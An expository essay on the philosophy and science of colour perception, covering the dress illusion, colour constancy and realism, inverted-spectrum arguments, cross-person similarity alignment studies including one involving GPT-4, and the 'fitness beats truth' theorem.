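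Other differences between people may also contribute. *Blue-Black or White-Gold?* (Rabin, Houser and colleagues, 2016) compared 17 people who saw white and gold with 19 who saw blue and black. The white–gold group had slightly denser macular pigment, which absorbs blue light before it reaches the cones (an average density of 0.49 against 0.41), and their brains' electrical response to the picture peaked later (130 milliseconds against 107). The groups were small, and Rabin and colleagues do not claim to have explained the disagreement. A difference in pigment also fits the Bayesian formula, since it changes $c$, the cone responses, and could decide a nearly balanced case. But it would mean that expectations about light do not fully explain why people disagree. Hesslinger and Carbon likewise found that blue–black viewers were slightly more likely to call plain, pale bluish colours blue, with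 no scene or illuminant to interpret.

### The philosophical argument from constancy

Constancy seems to support the view that colours are properties of objects. If a lemon's apparent colour stays the same while the light changes, the colour seems to belong to the lemon. Lyu (2024), in *Debunking Color Objectivism*, notes that people often cite constancy in support of this view, and counts Allen, who takes colours to be simple properties, among its defenders. David Hilbert made the argument for reflectance in 1987. Constancy suggests that colour corresponds to some property of objects that does not depend on the light, and reflectance is the obvious candidate.

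Cohen, in *Color Constancy as Counterfactual*, thinks that the stability of colours under changing light is only half of what we see. When a coffee cup is partly in sunlight and partly in shadow, the two parts look the same colour in one sense, since nobody thinks that the cup has two kinds of glaze. But they also look different, and anyone can see where the shadow falls. Both reactions appear in experiments with patches. People distinguish the sunlit and shaded patches when told to match hue and saturation, but treat them as the same when told to match the paper the patches are made of.

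Cohen proposes that constancy is a judgement about how things would look. To see the cup as one colour is to judge that its two parts would look alike if the same light fell on both. This fits both reactions, since two things can look different now even if they would look alike under the same light. It also predicts that matching by appearance should be quicker and easier than matching by paper, because judging whether the papers match starts from judging how they look. Cohen cites evidence from Arend and Reeves that it is.

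On this account, constancy does not show which of the cup's appearances reveals its true colour. Cohen also argues that realists use the evidence selectively. When apparent colour stays the same under a change of light, they take this as evidence that colour does not depend on the light, but when it changes, they dismiss the change as an illusion. Without an independent reason for calling it an illusion, they are assuming that colour does not depend on the light, which is what they set out to prove.

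Realists have a partial answer to the charge of selectivity. Under a lamp with a very narrow spectrum, many surfaces that differ in reflectance send the eye indistinguishable light, which is a reason to distrust how they look, whatever colours are. But this does not help realists choose between noon sunlight and an overcast sky, since both reveal most differences in reflectance. Realists can also say that the shaded part of the cup looks different only in lighting, not in colour. Cohen's own *Color Figures for "Color Constancy as Counterfactual"* gives this reply some support. Drawing a border between the sunlit and shaded parts makes them look much less alike in colour, perhaps because the viewer no longer takes the boundary for the edge of a shadow.

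Describing constancy as a judgement about what would happen in other circumstances may seem too demanding, since experiments have found constancy in goldfish and honeybees, which presumably do not think about imaginary lighting. Cohen can reply that the visual system computes the result without the animal thinking about it, but this reply moves Cohen's view closer to Hilbert's. If the two parts of a cup would look alike in any light that fell on both, that is a lasting fact about the cup, and it depends on the parts' reflectances. A visual system that reliably gets such facts right is responding to reflectance, whether or not reflectance is colour.

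### Whether the science takes sides

Hilbert required any realist theory to treat colours as properties that vision can detect, because there would be little point in defending colours that nobody could see. To show that reflectance is such a property, Hilbert relied on a 1986 result by the vision scientists Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell.

Natural reflectance curves are smooth, so it might be possible to describe each one as a mixture of a few standard curves. If two standard curves are enough, a scene with $s$ different surfaces under one light has $2s$ unknown numbers for the surfaces and, say, 3 for the light, while the cones supply $3s$ measurements. There are at least as many measurements as unknowns when $3s \geq 2s + 3$, which requires at least three surfaces. If each surface needs three standard curves, there are $3s + 3$ unknowns, always three more than the number of measurements.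 Maloney and Wandell showed that with two curves or fewer, three cone types can achieve perfect constancy.

Chirimuuta (2008), in *Reflectance realism and colour constancy*, points out that later work put this in doubt, because researchers needed more than five standard curves to reproduce natural images that people could not tell from the originals. Other cues in a real scene might make up for the missing information, so this finding does not settle whether vision can recover reflectance.

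Chirimuuta's main objection is that scientists disagree about what seeing is, and that more data may not settle the disagreement. One group, around Maloney, treats vision as working backwards from the light reaching the eye to the properties of objects. The other, around Qasim Zaidi, treats it as a set of useful shortcuts that need not represent reflectance. Both groups have studied the perception of greys, where the problem is simpler.

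Robilotto and Zaidi showed people four paper cups, two in bright light and two in dim light, and asked which one was a different grey from the rest. Most people seemed to choose the cup whose brightness differed most, without properly allowing for the difference in lighting. Boyaci, Maloney and Hersh had people judge the grey of a rectangle set at different angles to a lamp in a computer-generated scene. Their constancy was about halfway between none and perfect, which would happen if they judged the lamp's direction fairly well but underestimated its strength.

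Zaidi's and Maloney's groups both found partial constancy. Zaidi's group took this as evidence that vision does not recover reflectance, while Maloney's group took it as recovery with a wrong estimate of the light. Chirimuuta concludes that the scientific support for Hilbert's view is partly circular, since Maloney's approach already assumes that colour is a physical property for vision to find. Chirimuuta allows that one approach might eventually explain so much more than the other that its success would count as evidence for or against realism.

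The 2026 network reproduced much of people's behaviour by predicting reflectance, but this does not by itself support Hilbert, because the researchers trained it to predict reflectance. A network trained only to find the same object again in a new light might have done as well. This is an objection to moving directly from constancy to a theory of what colours are. It does not cast doubt on the finding, shared by both groups, that people's judgements of surfaces vary much less with the light than the signals from their cones do.

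### Constancy and tracking

A state that tracks a feature is better evidence of that feature if it stays the same when other things change. A bathroom scale that read higher on warm days would still respond to weight, but its owner would have to check the temperature before trusting it. By this standard, the apparent colours of surfaces are better evidence about those surfaces than the cone responses that give rise to them. In the example of the cards, changing the light cut the grey card's S-cone response by 60 per cent but did not change the rescaled response.

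When the brain corrects for the light, colour experience depends more on the surface and less on the lamp. This correction is a kind of construction, similar to adjusting wages for inflation. Nobody was ever paid the adjusted wage, but it is a better guide to what workers can buy. People often conclude that colour is less objective than the light because the brain constructs it, but for surfaces, this processing makes colour more objective.

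The correction preserves some information about the light. People can see both that part of a wall is in shadow and that the wall is one colour. In *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, three observers had an average index of 1.16 inside a shadow in a sunlit scene and 1.08 in a scene lit only by the sky, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They allowed for the light in the shadow about as well as when there was only one light.

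Constancy is weakest when the scene gives little or misleading information about the light. In one of Aston and colleagues' demonstrations, coloured lamps that kept changing made a corduroy with coloured flowers go from bright red to black. In a separate demonstration with similar lamps, a white dress kept looking white. Viewers may not notice when constancy fails. People who saw the photographed dress as white and gold were often as sure of it as people who saw it correctly. They were mistaken about the cloth itself, and looking at the dress in ordinary white light could correct the mistake. Aristotle mentions embroiderers who chose the wrong colours when they worked by lamplight, and shoppers still carry a jumper to the door to see it in daylight before buying it.

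## The inverted spectrum and whether colours look the same to everyone

People who saw the photograph of the dress differently also described it differently, but John Locke imagined a difference in colour experience that would never show in what people say. Suppose that violets look to Peter the way marigolds look to Paul, and vice versa. Both men learned their colour words from the same neighbours, so both call violets blue and marigolds yellow. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see how things look from there.

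Philosophers call this case the inverted spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that the name is misleading, because the spectrum doesn't change and marigolds stay yellow. Peter and Paul differ in their qualia, or what it is like for each of them to see a marigold.

Locke used the flower example in a chapter on whether ideas can be false (*Essay*, II.xxxii.15), and argued that neither man's ideas would be false. Peter can tell the flowers apart, pick the one he wants and understand what people say about them, because violets always give him one experience and marigolds always give him another. Locke treats colour experiences rather like library labels, which work equally well whether red marks history books and blue marks science books or the other way round.

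Locke suspected that people's colour experiences are much alike. He said there were many reasons to think so but did not give them, since the question had little practical use. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had guessed the opposite in the 1670s, at least for red, yellow and blue. Neither had any evidence, and in 1990 the philosopher Ned Block still thought that "we simply do not know" whether some people's colours are inverted.

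### Turning the hue circle

The swap stays hidden only if every hue changes and the resemblances between hues are preserved. If Peter differed from Paul only in how he saw the two flowers, he would say that marigolds look more like plums than like oranges, and people would soon notice. The obvious way to meet both conditions is to turn the hue circle halfway round.

Put the four unique hues a quarter of a turn apart, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°. If Paul sees a thing as having the hue at angle $h$, Peter sees it as having the hue

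$$I(h) = h + 180^\circ$$

less 360° if the sum goes past a full turn.

| What both men look at | Paul's hue | Peter's hue |
|---|---|---|
| Red postbox | 0°, red | 180°, green |
| Orange | 45°, orange | 225°, blue-green |
| Lemon | 90°, yellow | 270°, blue |
| Noon sky | 270°, blue | 90°, yellow |

The postbox and the orange are 45° apart on the hue circle for both men, and every other pair of things is the same distance apart for Peter as for Paul, so they agree about which hues resemble which. They also agree that orange is a mixture of hues and yellow is not. A smaller rotation of 45° would also have preserved the distances, but Peter would then see the postbox as orange and deny that any red is free of other hues.

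The half-turn works neatly because this circle places the four unique hues at equal distances. But among real colours, vivid yellows are lighter than vivid blues, so Paul will say that a lemon is lighter than a cobalt vase. Peter will say the vase is lighter, because the lemon gives him the experience that Paul has from a vivid blue.

Pairs of hues also differ in how many distinguishable shades lie between them. The Munsell system, a standard set of painted chips, puts red, yellow, green, blue and purple at equal intervals on a circle of 100 steps. There are 20 steps from yellow to green and 40 from blue through purple to red. If Peter sees red as green and blue as yellow, his 40 steps of purple have to fit into 20 steps of yellowish green, and he will confuse some purple threads that Paul can tell apart. Rotating the circle by half a turn instead keeps the number of steps the same, but red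 then lands midway between green and blue, so unique hues turn into mixtures. This objection is weaker if unique hues are not special, as some researchers now suspect, but the lemon and the vase would still reveal Peter's inversion.

Peter would also have trouble with brown. A dark yellow is brown, which most people count as a different colour from yellow, whereas a dark blue is still blue. To Peter, a bar of chocolate would look like a darker version of a lemon, but a navy jacket would not look like a darker version of the sky. The case Locke described is therefore impossible, at least if Peter is otherwise a normal human and the swap is a half-turn.

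### Whether any swap could stay hidden

The psychologist Stephen Palmer looked for colour swaps that allow for vivid yellows being lighter than vivid blues. Each colour can be described by three numbers: $a$ is how red it is (negative for green), $b$ is how yellow it is (negative for blue), and $\ell$ is how much lighter it is than a middle grey (negative if darker). In made-up units, a vivid yellow might be (0, 1, 0.6) and a vivid blue (0, −1, −0.6).

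| Swap | New colour | What vivid yellow turns into |
|---|---|---|
| Half-turn of the hue circle | $(-a, -b, \ell)$ | (0, −1, 0.6), a blue as vivid as cobalt and as light as a lemon, which does not exist |
| Red with green | $(-a, b, \ell)$ | (0, 1, 0.6), vivid yellow |
| Blue with yellow, and black with white | $(a, -b, -\ell)$ | (0, −1, −0.6), vivid blue |
| All three pairs | $(-a, -b, -\ell)$ | (0, −1, −0.6), vivid blue |

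Only a half-turn of the hue circle changes yellow into a colour that nobody has ever seen, but the other inversions have different problems. For example, swapping red with green exchanges purples for blue-greens, and people can distinguish more purples than blue-greens.

The remaining two swaps exchange black and white. When the lamps go out, a room gets darker and harder to see, but to someone with black and white reversed it would get whiter until he saw nothing but white. Justin Broackes argued in 2007 that black and white cannot change places, because they are connected differently with light, shadow and visibility. According to *The Inverted Spectrum*, an annotated bibliography from Simon Fraser University, Broackes also concluded that yellow and blue cannot change places, since that would mean swapping light with dark. Seeing only white in a dark room would be odd, but it may not be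 impossible, since skiers in a whiteout see nothing but white.

Some defenders of the inverted spectrum replied that the shape of human colour space doesn't matter. Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher, observed in 1975 that old films and photographs show us what it would be like to see only black, white and greys, and that this range could be reversed, so that black changed places with white and light greys with dark ones. Block imagined people much like us who find it as natural to have a special word for pale green as for pale red, and suggested that genetic engineers might even produce them. If creatures of any sort could have their colours swapped without any change in behaviour, a theory that defines experiences by their causes and effects would be false of those creatures, and it would be odd if it were true only of us.

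Kalderon and Hilbert (2000), in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, argue that no creature could have a perfectly symmetrical range of colour experiences. On their view, what it is like to see a colour depends entirely on its place in the pattern of resemblances among colours. If the pattern were symmetrical, two hues that mirrored each other would have the same place in it, and so would be the same hue. They conclude that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". Their reasoning is sound if resemblances are all there is to colour experience, but the inverted spectrum was supposed to make us doubt that.

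Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, similarly argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with identical relations among them. By contrast, *The scrambling theorem* offers a mathematical proof that any rearrangement of colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not colour space is symmetrical. The basic idea is that if we rearrange Peter's colour experiences in any way, and rearrange what he does with each of them to match, then whatever experience he now has from lemons will make him say "yellow" and judge that lemons look more like bananas than like plums.

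Peter will then behave exactly like Paul. But the proof assumes that an experience of blue would still be an experience of blue if Peter judged it to be close to orange and far from purple. Harrison, Kalderon and Hilbert would deny this, so the theorem can't settle their disagreement with Block.

### Using inversion against functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Being in pain, for example, is being in a state that injuries cause and that makes people groan, worry and reach for aspirin. If tomatoes look to Peter the way grass looks to Paul, but Peter's experience of tomatoes has the same causes and effects as Paul's, then functionalism leaves out what the experience is like.

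Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* retells a story by Block that is meant to make an inverted spectrum believable. Surgeons operate on your visual system to swap how red and green look to you. The next day, strawberries look green and you know something is wrong. Over the following years you learn to call them red again, first with effort and then without thinking, though you remember they used to look different. Decades later you lose your memory of everything before and during that period. You now talk and act as you did before the operation, but nothing has reversed the operation's effect on how strawberries look, so they should still look the way grass did before it.

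Daniel Dennett doubts the last step. Once you have lost your memory, nothing seems wrong to you, and Dennett sees no reason to insist that anything is still wrong. David Cole thinks the question is empirical. People who wear goggles that turn the world upside down learn to get about, and Cole takes the research to suggest that their experience returns to normal along with their behaviour. If so, your strawberries would gradually have gone back to looking red. But psychologists dispute whether the world ever looks upright through the goggles or whether people just get used to seeing it upside down.

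The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further problem that inversion adds little to the case against functionalism. If imagining something is enough to show that it is possible, a person who behaves just like Paul but has no experiences is a simpler counterexample. If imagining is not enough, the inverted spectrum also fails as a counterexample. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine gold with a different atomic number, but such gold is impossible.

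### Inverted Earth

Inversion can also be used to argue more directly about what colours are. Many reflectance realists accept representationalism, the view that what an experience represents determines what it is like to have it. On this view, an experience of seeing blue feels the way it does because it represents something as blue.

Block's best-known argument against this view is set on Inverted Earth, a planet where the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants use colour words the other way round, so they call the yellow sky "blue". While you sleep, scientists put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. The lenses cancel the difference, so when you wake up the sky looks the same as before, and you mistakenly call it blue.

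Fifty years later, Block argues, you are no longer mistaken. You have talked to these people for most of your life, so by "blue" you now mean yellow, as they do. Yellow skies have caused your sky experiences for decades, so those experiences now represent yellow. But the sky still looks just as it did on the first morning, so Block concludes that what an experience represents cannot determine what it is like.

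A representationalist can dispute either half of this. Some philosophers think that a state of the visual system represents whatever it evolved to indicate, and fifty years is far too short to change that. Byrne and Hilbert, who rely on no theory of representation, need not accept that your experiences ever come to represent yellow. Fred Dretske denied that what an experience is like depends only on what is going on inside the head, which allows your experience of the sky to change without your noticing. That is hard to believe, so denying that your experiences come to represent yellow seems the better reply, though it means that a person could be wrong about the colour of the sky for fifty years while agreeing with all the neighbours and having no practical difficulty.

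### Shoemaker's appearance properties

Shoemaker thought that representationalism could survive if experience represents more than colours. *Content, Character and Color I* (Shoemaker 2002) holds that objects have colours whether or not anyone is looking, and that an inverted person need not be misperceiving them. Suppose Peter's colour experience has been inverted relative to Paul's since birth, and both are looking at a ripe tomato. Peter finds ripe tomatoes as easily as Paul does and means the same by "red", so it would be arbitrary to say that only Peter sees the tomato wrongly. If both see it correctly, both see it as red. Yet their experiences differ, and if that difference lies in what the experiences represent, they must represent something besides red.

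Shoemaker calls these further properties appearance properties. Roughly, the tomato has one disposition to cause the kind of experience Paul has and another to cause the kind Peter has. In 1994 Shoemaker had said that a tomato has an appearance property only while it is causing the experience, so the tomato would lose the property whenever someone closed the refrigerator door on it. The dispositional view avoids this problem because the tomato keeps its dispositions when no one sees it.

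Relationalists have a simpler account, on which the tomato is red for Paul and green for Peter. Shoemaker rejected it because an overnight change in everyone's eyes, the kind of case Averill imagined, would not turn grass red. This is a good reason to distinguish colours from appearance properties. But when we look at a tomato, we seem to see one redness on its skin, and it is hard to find a second, unnamed property there.

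Kalderon and Hilbert tried to do without appearance properties by using the idea, which reflectance realists apply to goldfish, that different visual systems select different properties of the same object. Kalderon (2007), in *The Multiply Qualitative*, borrows a comparison from the philosopher H. H. Price, in which a hand picking a bun from a counter determines which bun it takes but doesn't make the bun.

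Shoemaker replies that two species might select the same property but find it similar to different things. They would then see the same colour in different ways. He compares this to a coin that gets a Coke from one machine and a Pepsi from another, when the machines differ only in their stock. The coin does not have a separate property for each drink. Kalderon thinks such overlaps are improbable but grants that they seem possible. He explores the idea that one colour has several qualitative natures and each species sees a different one. This rescues the theory, but it is not obviously simpler than saying that one colour has several appearances.

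### Men whose cone pigments may be swapped

In 1996 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argued that some people may really have inverted colour experiences. In one kind of red–green colour blindness, the cones that should contain L pigment contain M pigment, and in another, the cones that should contain M pigment contain L pigment. A man who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments swapped. An abstract of her paper cites a 1974 estimate by Piantanida that this is true of 14 men in 10,000.

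Such a man would pass every test for colour blindness, since he could make all the usual distinctions. But light from a tomato would most strongly stimulate the nerves that in other people respond most strongly to green light. If those nerves determine what he experiences, red and green are swapped for him, and neither he nor his optician would know.

The argument depends on L and M cones connecting differently to the brain, whichever pigment they contain. Vision scientists have since found hardly any difference between the two types apart from the pigment. If the pigment is what makes a cone an L cone, a man with "swapped" pigments has his L and M cones in unusual places, and his brain sorts out their signals as everyone's does. In any case, his experiences could not be an exact swap of Paul's, because he can tell apart more purples than Paul can blue-greens.

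Nida-Rümelin's more general conclusion holds up better. Scientists took the hypothesis of swapped pigments seriously, and a philosopher who says that inversion makes no sense would have to call that hypothesis nonsense. It is much more likely that the hypothesis is intelligible, though it may be false.

### Matching colours without their names

Researchers can't observe other people's experiences directly, but they can compare how similar people say colours look. For *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. Participants saw pairs drawn from 93 colours online and rated how different the two looked on a scale from 0 to 7. There are 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour with itself, and no participant rated more than 162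 of them, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time.

An ordinary comparison would check whether the two groups gave the red–orange pair similar ratings. That assumes that one group's experience of red things corresponds to the other's, which is the question being tested. Kawakita and colleagues therefore removed the colour names. For each group, they placed the colours as points in a space so that the distances between them fitted the ratings. A computer then matched the points in one set to those in the other using only the two sets of distances.

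The method is like matching two maps without place names. Suppose one group puts red and orange 2 units apart, red and blue 6, and orange and blue 7. The other group has three unnamed colours, with A and B 7 units apart, B and C 2, and A and C 6. The distances agree only if A is blue, B is orange and C is red. With 93 colours there are too many possible matchings to check one by one, and ratings are never exact, so the program searches for a matching that preserves the distances as closely as possible. It can also match a colour to several candidates, with a probability for each. The researchers use the names only at the end, to count the correct matches.

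They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct partner was the most likely match, or among the five most likely.

| Groups compared | Likeliest match | Five likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

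The program worked only because colour space is irregular, with the same asymmetries that would expose Peter. If red and green had been perfect mirror images, the program could have matched red with green as easily as with red.

As expected, colour-blind people's reds and greens lie closer together. But the ratings of typical and colour-blind groups still had a correlation of 0.66, which could easily be mistaken for broad agreement. Two typical groups had a correlation of 0.88 in the example the researchers describe. In simulations, pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance, so the matching detects differences that a correlation misses.

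The study compared groups rather than individuals, and pooling ratings from 128 people could hide many personal differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person to compare individuals reliably. The ratings may also reflect what people know about colours, not just how the colours look.

The researchers also consider a match necessary but not sufficient for two people's experiences to be the same. If Peter's inversion were perfect, he would give the same ratings as Paul, and the program would match his red with Paul's red. They suggest that a mismatch is more informative, because people whose colours have different patterns of resemblance must have different experiences.

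### What language models add to the argument

Some news coverage was less cautious, with *New Scientist* describing the study as the strongest evidence yet that people have the same experiences of colour. Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects that people's colour experiences could have the same structure without being the same. He points to large language models, which are programs that learn from text. They can estimate how similar colours are from the codes that web designers use for them, but this doesn't show that they see colours.

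In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave two of OpenAI's models the codes for the same 93 colours. GPT-4's similarity ratings matched those of people with typical vision for 91.4 per cent of the colours, and those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, matched for 11.8 per cent. The researchers compared GPT-4 with the average of all 426 people, which is steadier than the averages of 128 people, so the 91.4 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another.

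Kawakita and colleagues agree that the result does not make GPT-4 conscious, so Allen's objection applies to the coverage more than to their paper. The objection can also be taken too far. GPT-4 learned from text by people who could see, and could have picked up the pattern of resemblances from what they wrote, whereas Paul did not copy his pattern from Peter. Both men have human eyes and brains, and similar causes probably have similar effects. The language models show that a shared structure can arise without shared experience, but not that this is a likely explanation when two people share a structure.

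Allen also points out an awkward consequence of defining experiences by their relations. If two people's reds differ, every other colour stands in a different relation to red, so all their other colours must differ too. Since no two people's ratings are likely to agree exactly, it would follow that no two people share any colour experience. A defender could instead claim only that people's experiences are similar to some degree, which is what the alignment method measures.

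### Reading colours from other people's brains

It is easier to check whether people's colour experiences have similar causes by studying their brains than by talking to them. In *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific and Shared across Human Brains* (2025), Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned the brains of people looking at colours. They trained a program on some people's brain responses, then used it to work out which colour another person was seeing, without training it on that person's responses to colour.

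To compare one brain with another, researchers first mapped which parts of each person's visual cortex respond to which parts of the visual field. Colours produced uneven responses across these maps, and the unevenness was similar from person to person. A program could identify colours from activity in several visual areas.

If a large share of people had their red and green signals exchanged at these stages, we would expect the program to confuse the two colours in those people. Its success is evidence against that, but it doesn't exclude a rare inversion or one that arises later in the brain. The patterns could also reflect how the cortex is laid out and have little to do with what colours look like.

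The brain's responses to opposite colours are also asymmetric. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color* reports that visual area V2 responds about 60 per cent more strongly to red than to green and about a third more strongly to blue than to yellow. A man who saw red and green swapped might have the stronger response to green. Scanning men with swapped cone pigments would therefore test Nida-Rümelin's hypothesis better than asking them about the colour of strawberries.

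What such a scan would prove depends on how experience is related to the brain. According to Ross, Shoemaker identified each colour feeling with a state of the nervous system and thought that causes and effects could explain only the resemblances between feelings. If Shoemaker was right, two people in the same relevant state have the same experience. Critics such as Chalmers reply that describing the neurons doesn't explain why they go with one feeling rather than another. Even if they are right, we can have good evidence that two things go together without knowing why, as sailors did with the moon and the tides.

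### What could settle it

Tests in which people name colours, sort colour chips or rate similarities can show that two people's experiences differ. They have already revealed small differences. People with normal vision disagree about which green is neither bluish nor yellowish, so colours do not look exactly the same to everyone. But these tests could not detect a perfect inversion, because two people whose experiences were inverted relative to each other would still give matching answers.

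More evidence could come from someone whose colour experience changed in adulthood, as in Block's story but without the loss of memory. That person could say whether grass looked different. With enough such cases, scientists might learn which changes in the brain alter how colours look, and could then check whether Peter and Paul differ in those ways. They would still be assuming that a brain state that goes with a certain experience in one person does so in others. Someone who thinks that two people could be physically identical and still see different colours would not accept this assumption, and no experiment could change their mind.

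It does not matter for tracking who is right, because Peter's experiences vary with the reflectances of tomatoes, lemons and grass just as Paul's do. Inversion is a problem only for those who think colour experience must do more than track. On Campbell's view, for example, an experience of yellow gets its character from the yellow of the lemon. If so, Peter and Paul can't both be seeing the lemon as it is, even though they can sort fruit by colour equally well.

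A sudden inversion would cause mistakes for a while. The patient in Block's story would pick unripe strawberries the morning after his operation. After tasting a few, he would learn to pick the ones that looked green.

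## Whether evolution shaped perception for truth or for use

The patient who learned to pick green-looking strawberries would eat as well as he did before his operation. Natural selection favours animals that find food and escape predators, whatever their experiences are like, so accurate perception would have spread only if it helped them do such things. Most vision scientists think it did. A few think accuracy gave animals no advantage, and that we misperceive far more than colour.

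### Reconstruction, best guess or interface

The neuroscientist David Marr thought human vision reconstructs the scene. The image on the retina is flat, and many arrangements of objects could have produced it, so the visual system has to work out which surfaces are really there. Marr did not think all animals do this. Strictly speaking, he wrote in *Vision* (1982), a frog detects "small, moving, black spots of about the right size" and not flies. But he thought visual systems had gradually evolved to represent more objective features of the world.

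Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, calls perception a "controlled hallucination". In *Being You* (2021), he argues that it is like a hallucination because the brain generates what we experience by constantly predicting what is causing its sensory signals. It is controlled because the brain revises its predictions when the signals don't fit. If someone replaces a tomato with a lemon, the prediction of red fails and the experience changes. The Bayesian account of the dress is a theory of this kind.

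In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) doubt that evolution treated humans so differently from frogs. They compare perception to a computer desktop. A text file may appear on the screen as a blue rectangle, but the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. The icon hides the circuits and lets people get on with their work. Many vision scientists already think that colours are like this, but Hoffman and colleagues say the same of shapes, physical objects, space and time. They think we should take what we perceive seriously but not literally, so they still wouldn't pick up a rattlesnake, just as they wouldn't carelessly drag an icon to the trash.

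Comparing perception to a computer desktop is less sceptical than it sounds. An icon disappears when someone deletes the file, and a folder shown inside another folder is also inside it in the computer's filing system. Hoffman and colleagues accept the point about folders, but say that their theory depends on a definition, not on the metaphor. They define a strict interface as a way of perceiving that preserves no order, distance or other structure of the world, apart from what is needed to assign probabilities to events. Which perception occurs still depends on the state of the world, so even a strict interface can track something about it.

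### Seeing how much and seeing how good

Hoffman and colleagues support their theory with games in which creatures compete for resources. Suppose that pools in a dry country hold between 0 and 100 units of water, with all amounts equally likely. Too little water leaves an animal thirsty and too much drowns it. If $w$ is the amount of water, let the payoff, which stands for the effect on survival and reproduction, be

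$$\text{payoff} = 100 - 2\,|w - 50|$$

Two creatures each see only two colours, green and red. The measurer sees a pool as green if it has more than 50 units, and the taster sees it as green if it has between 25 and 75. Each sees all other pools as red. Both go to green pools when they can, and choose at random between pools of the same colour.

| Water in the two pools | Payoffs | Measurer gets | Taster gets |
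|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 90 | 60 and 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 45 and 95 | 90 and 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 and 60 | 20 and 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 35 and 55 | 70 and 90 | 90 | 80 on average |
| 15 and 80 | 30 and 40 | 40 | 35 on average |

The measurer sometimes does better, but only by luck, because its green and red pools are both worth 50 on average. Its colours carry information about water, but that information doesn't help it choose a pool. The taster's green pools are worth 75 on average and its red ones 25. When it chooses between two random pools, at least one is green three times out of four, so it averages 62.5. If creatures with higher payoffs have more offspring, tasters will replace measurers.

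The measurer does worse partly because it has too few colours. With four colours, changing at 25, 50 and 75 units, it could learn to go to the two middle colours and would do exactly as well as the two-colour taster. But a taster with four colours would beat it again, with an average of about 65.6, because the measurer uses some of its colours to distinguish amounts of water that have the same payoff.

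Hoffman and colleagues describe a simulation by Justin Mark (2013) in which ways of seeing could evolve. Robots collected cans from squares that held between 0 and 10, and earned the most from squares with 5. Each robot saw a square as red or green, according to inherited rules that were random at the start. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans as one colour and all other squares as the other, so their colours did not separate few cans from many.

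### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues tried to go beyond particular games and prove a general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They imagine two animals with the same senses and a limited number of possible sensations. Both animals know how common each state of the world is, how likely it is to produce each sensation, and what it is worth to them. The animals differ only in how they use this knowledge. One uses the truth strategy, working out the most probable cause of each sensation and acting as if it were the actual cause. The other uses the fitness-only strategy, averaging the payoffs of all the possible causes, weighted by their probabilities.

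In the paper's example there are three foods and two sensations, which could be a sweet smell and a sharp smell.

| Food | How common | Chance of a sweet smell | Chance of a sharp smell | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

By Bayes' rule, food with a sweet smell is excellent with probability 1/13, fair with probability 9/13 and poor with probability 3/13. For food with a sharp smell, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. An animal with the truth strategy takes the sweet-smelling food to be fair and the sharp-smelling food to be poor, so it chooses the sweet one. The average payoffs are

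$$\text{sweet: } \frac{20 + 9 \times 4 + 3 \times 3}{13} = 5 \qquad \text{sharp: } \frac{20 + 4 + 3 \times 3}{5} = 6.6$$

so an animal with the fitness-only strategy chooses the sharp-smelling food and does better. It has allowed for the chance that the food is excellent, which the truth strategy ignores.

According to the theorem, if we draw the payoffs and the frequencies of the world's states at random from all the possibilities, and there are $n$ sensory states, the fitness-only strategy will drive the truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least

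$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

This is 7/9, or about 78 per cent, with ten sensory states and about 98 per cent with a hundred. With three or fewer, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Fitness-only is sure to win only when the two strategies favour different sensations, so the proof depends on how often they do. Prakash and colleagues treat all possible pairings of favourites as equally likely. But the most probable cause of a sensation also contributes most to the weighted average, unless its payoff is small, so the two strategies should often favour the same sensation. If each sensation had only one possible cause, they would always make the same choice. The figure of 78 per cent is therefore not a good estimate for animals whose senses leave little doubt about the cause of a sensation.

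A more basic problem is that the truth strategy makes poor use of accurate beliefs, because it considers only the most probable state of the world. Someone who thinks a mushroom has a one in five chance of being deadly does not eat it, even though it is probably harmless. Both animals in the theorem have the same accurate beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, and the winner makes fuller use of them. The theorem is a good argument against the idea that perception should supply only the most probable scene, but it does not show that the fittest animals know nothing about the world.

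Prakash and colleagues reply that they gave both animals beliefs about the world only so the strategies could compete on equal terms. In the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the result depends on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. They think this assumption is mistaken and that the brain chooses among its own representations. But the theorem then leaves open how well an animal with no beliefs about the world would do. Worden (2024), in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that the fittest possible animal would choose its actions as if it were solving an equation much like Bayes' rule, and that for such an animal "fitness needs truth".

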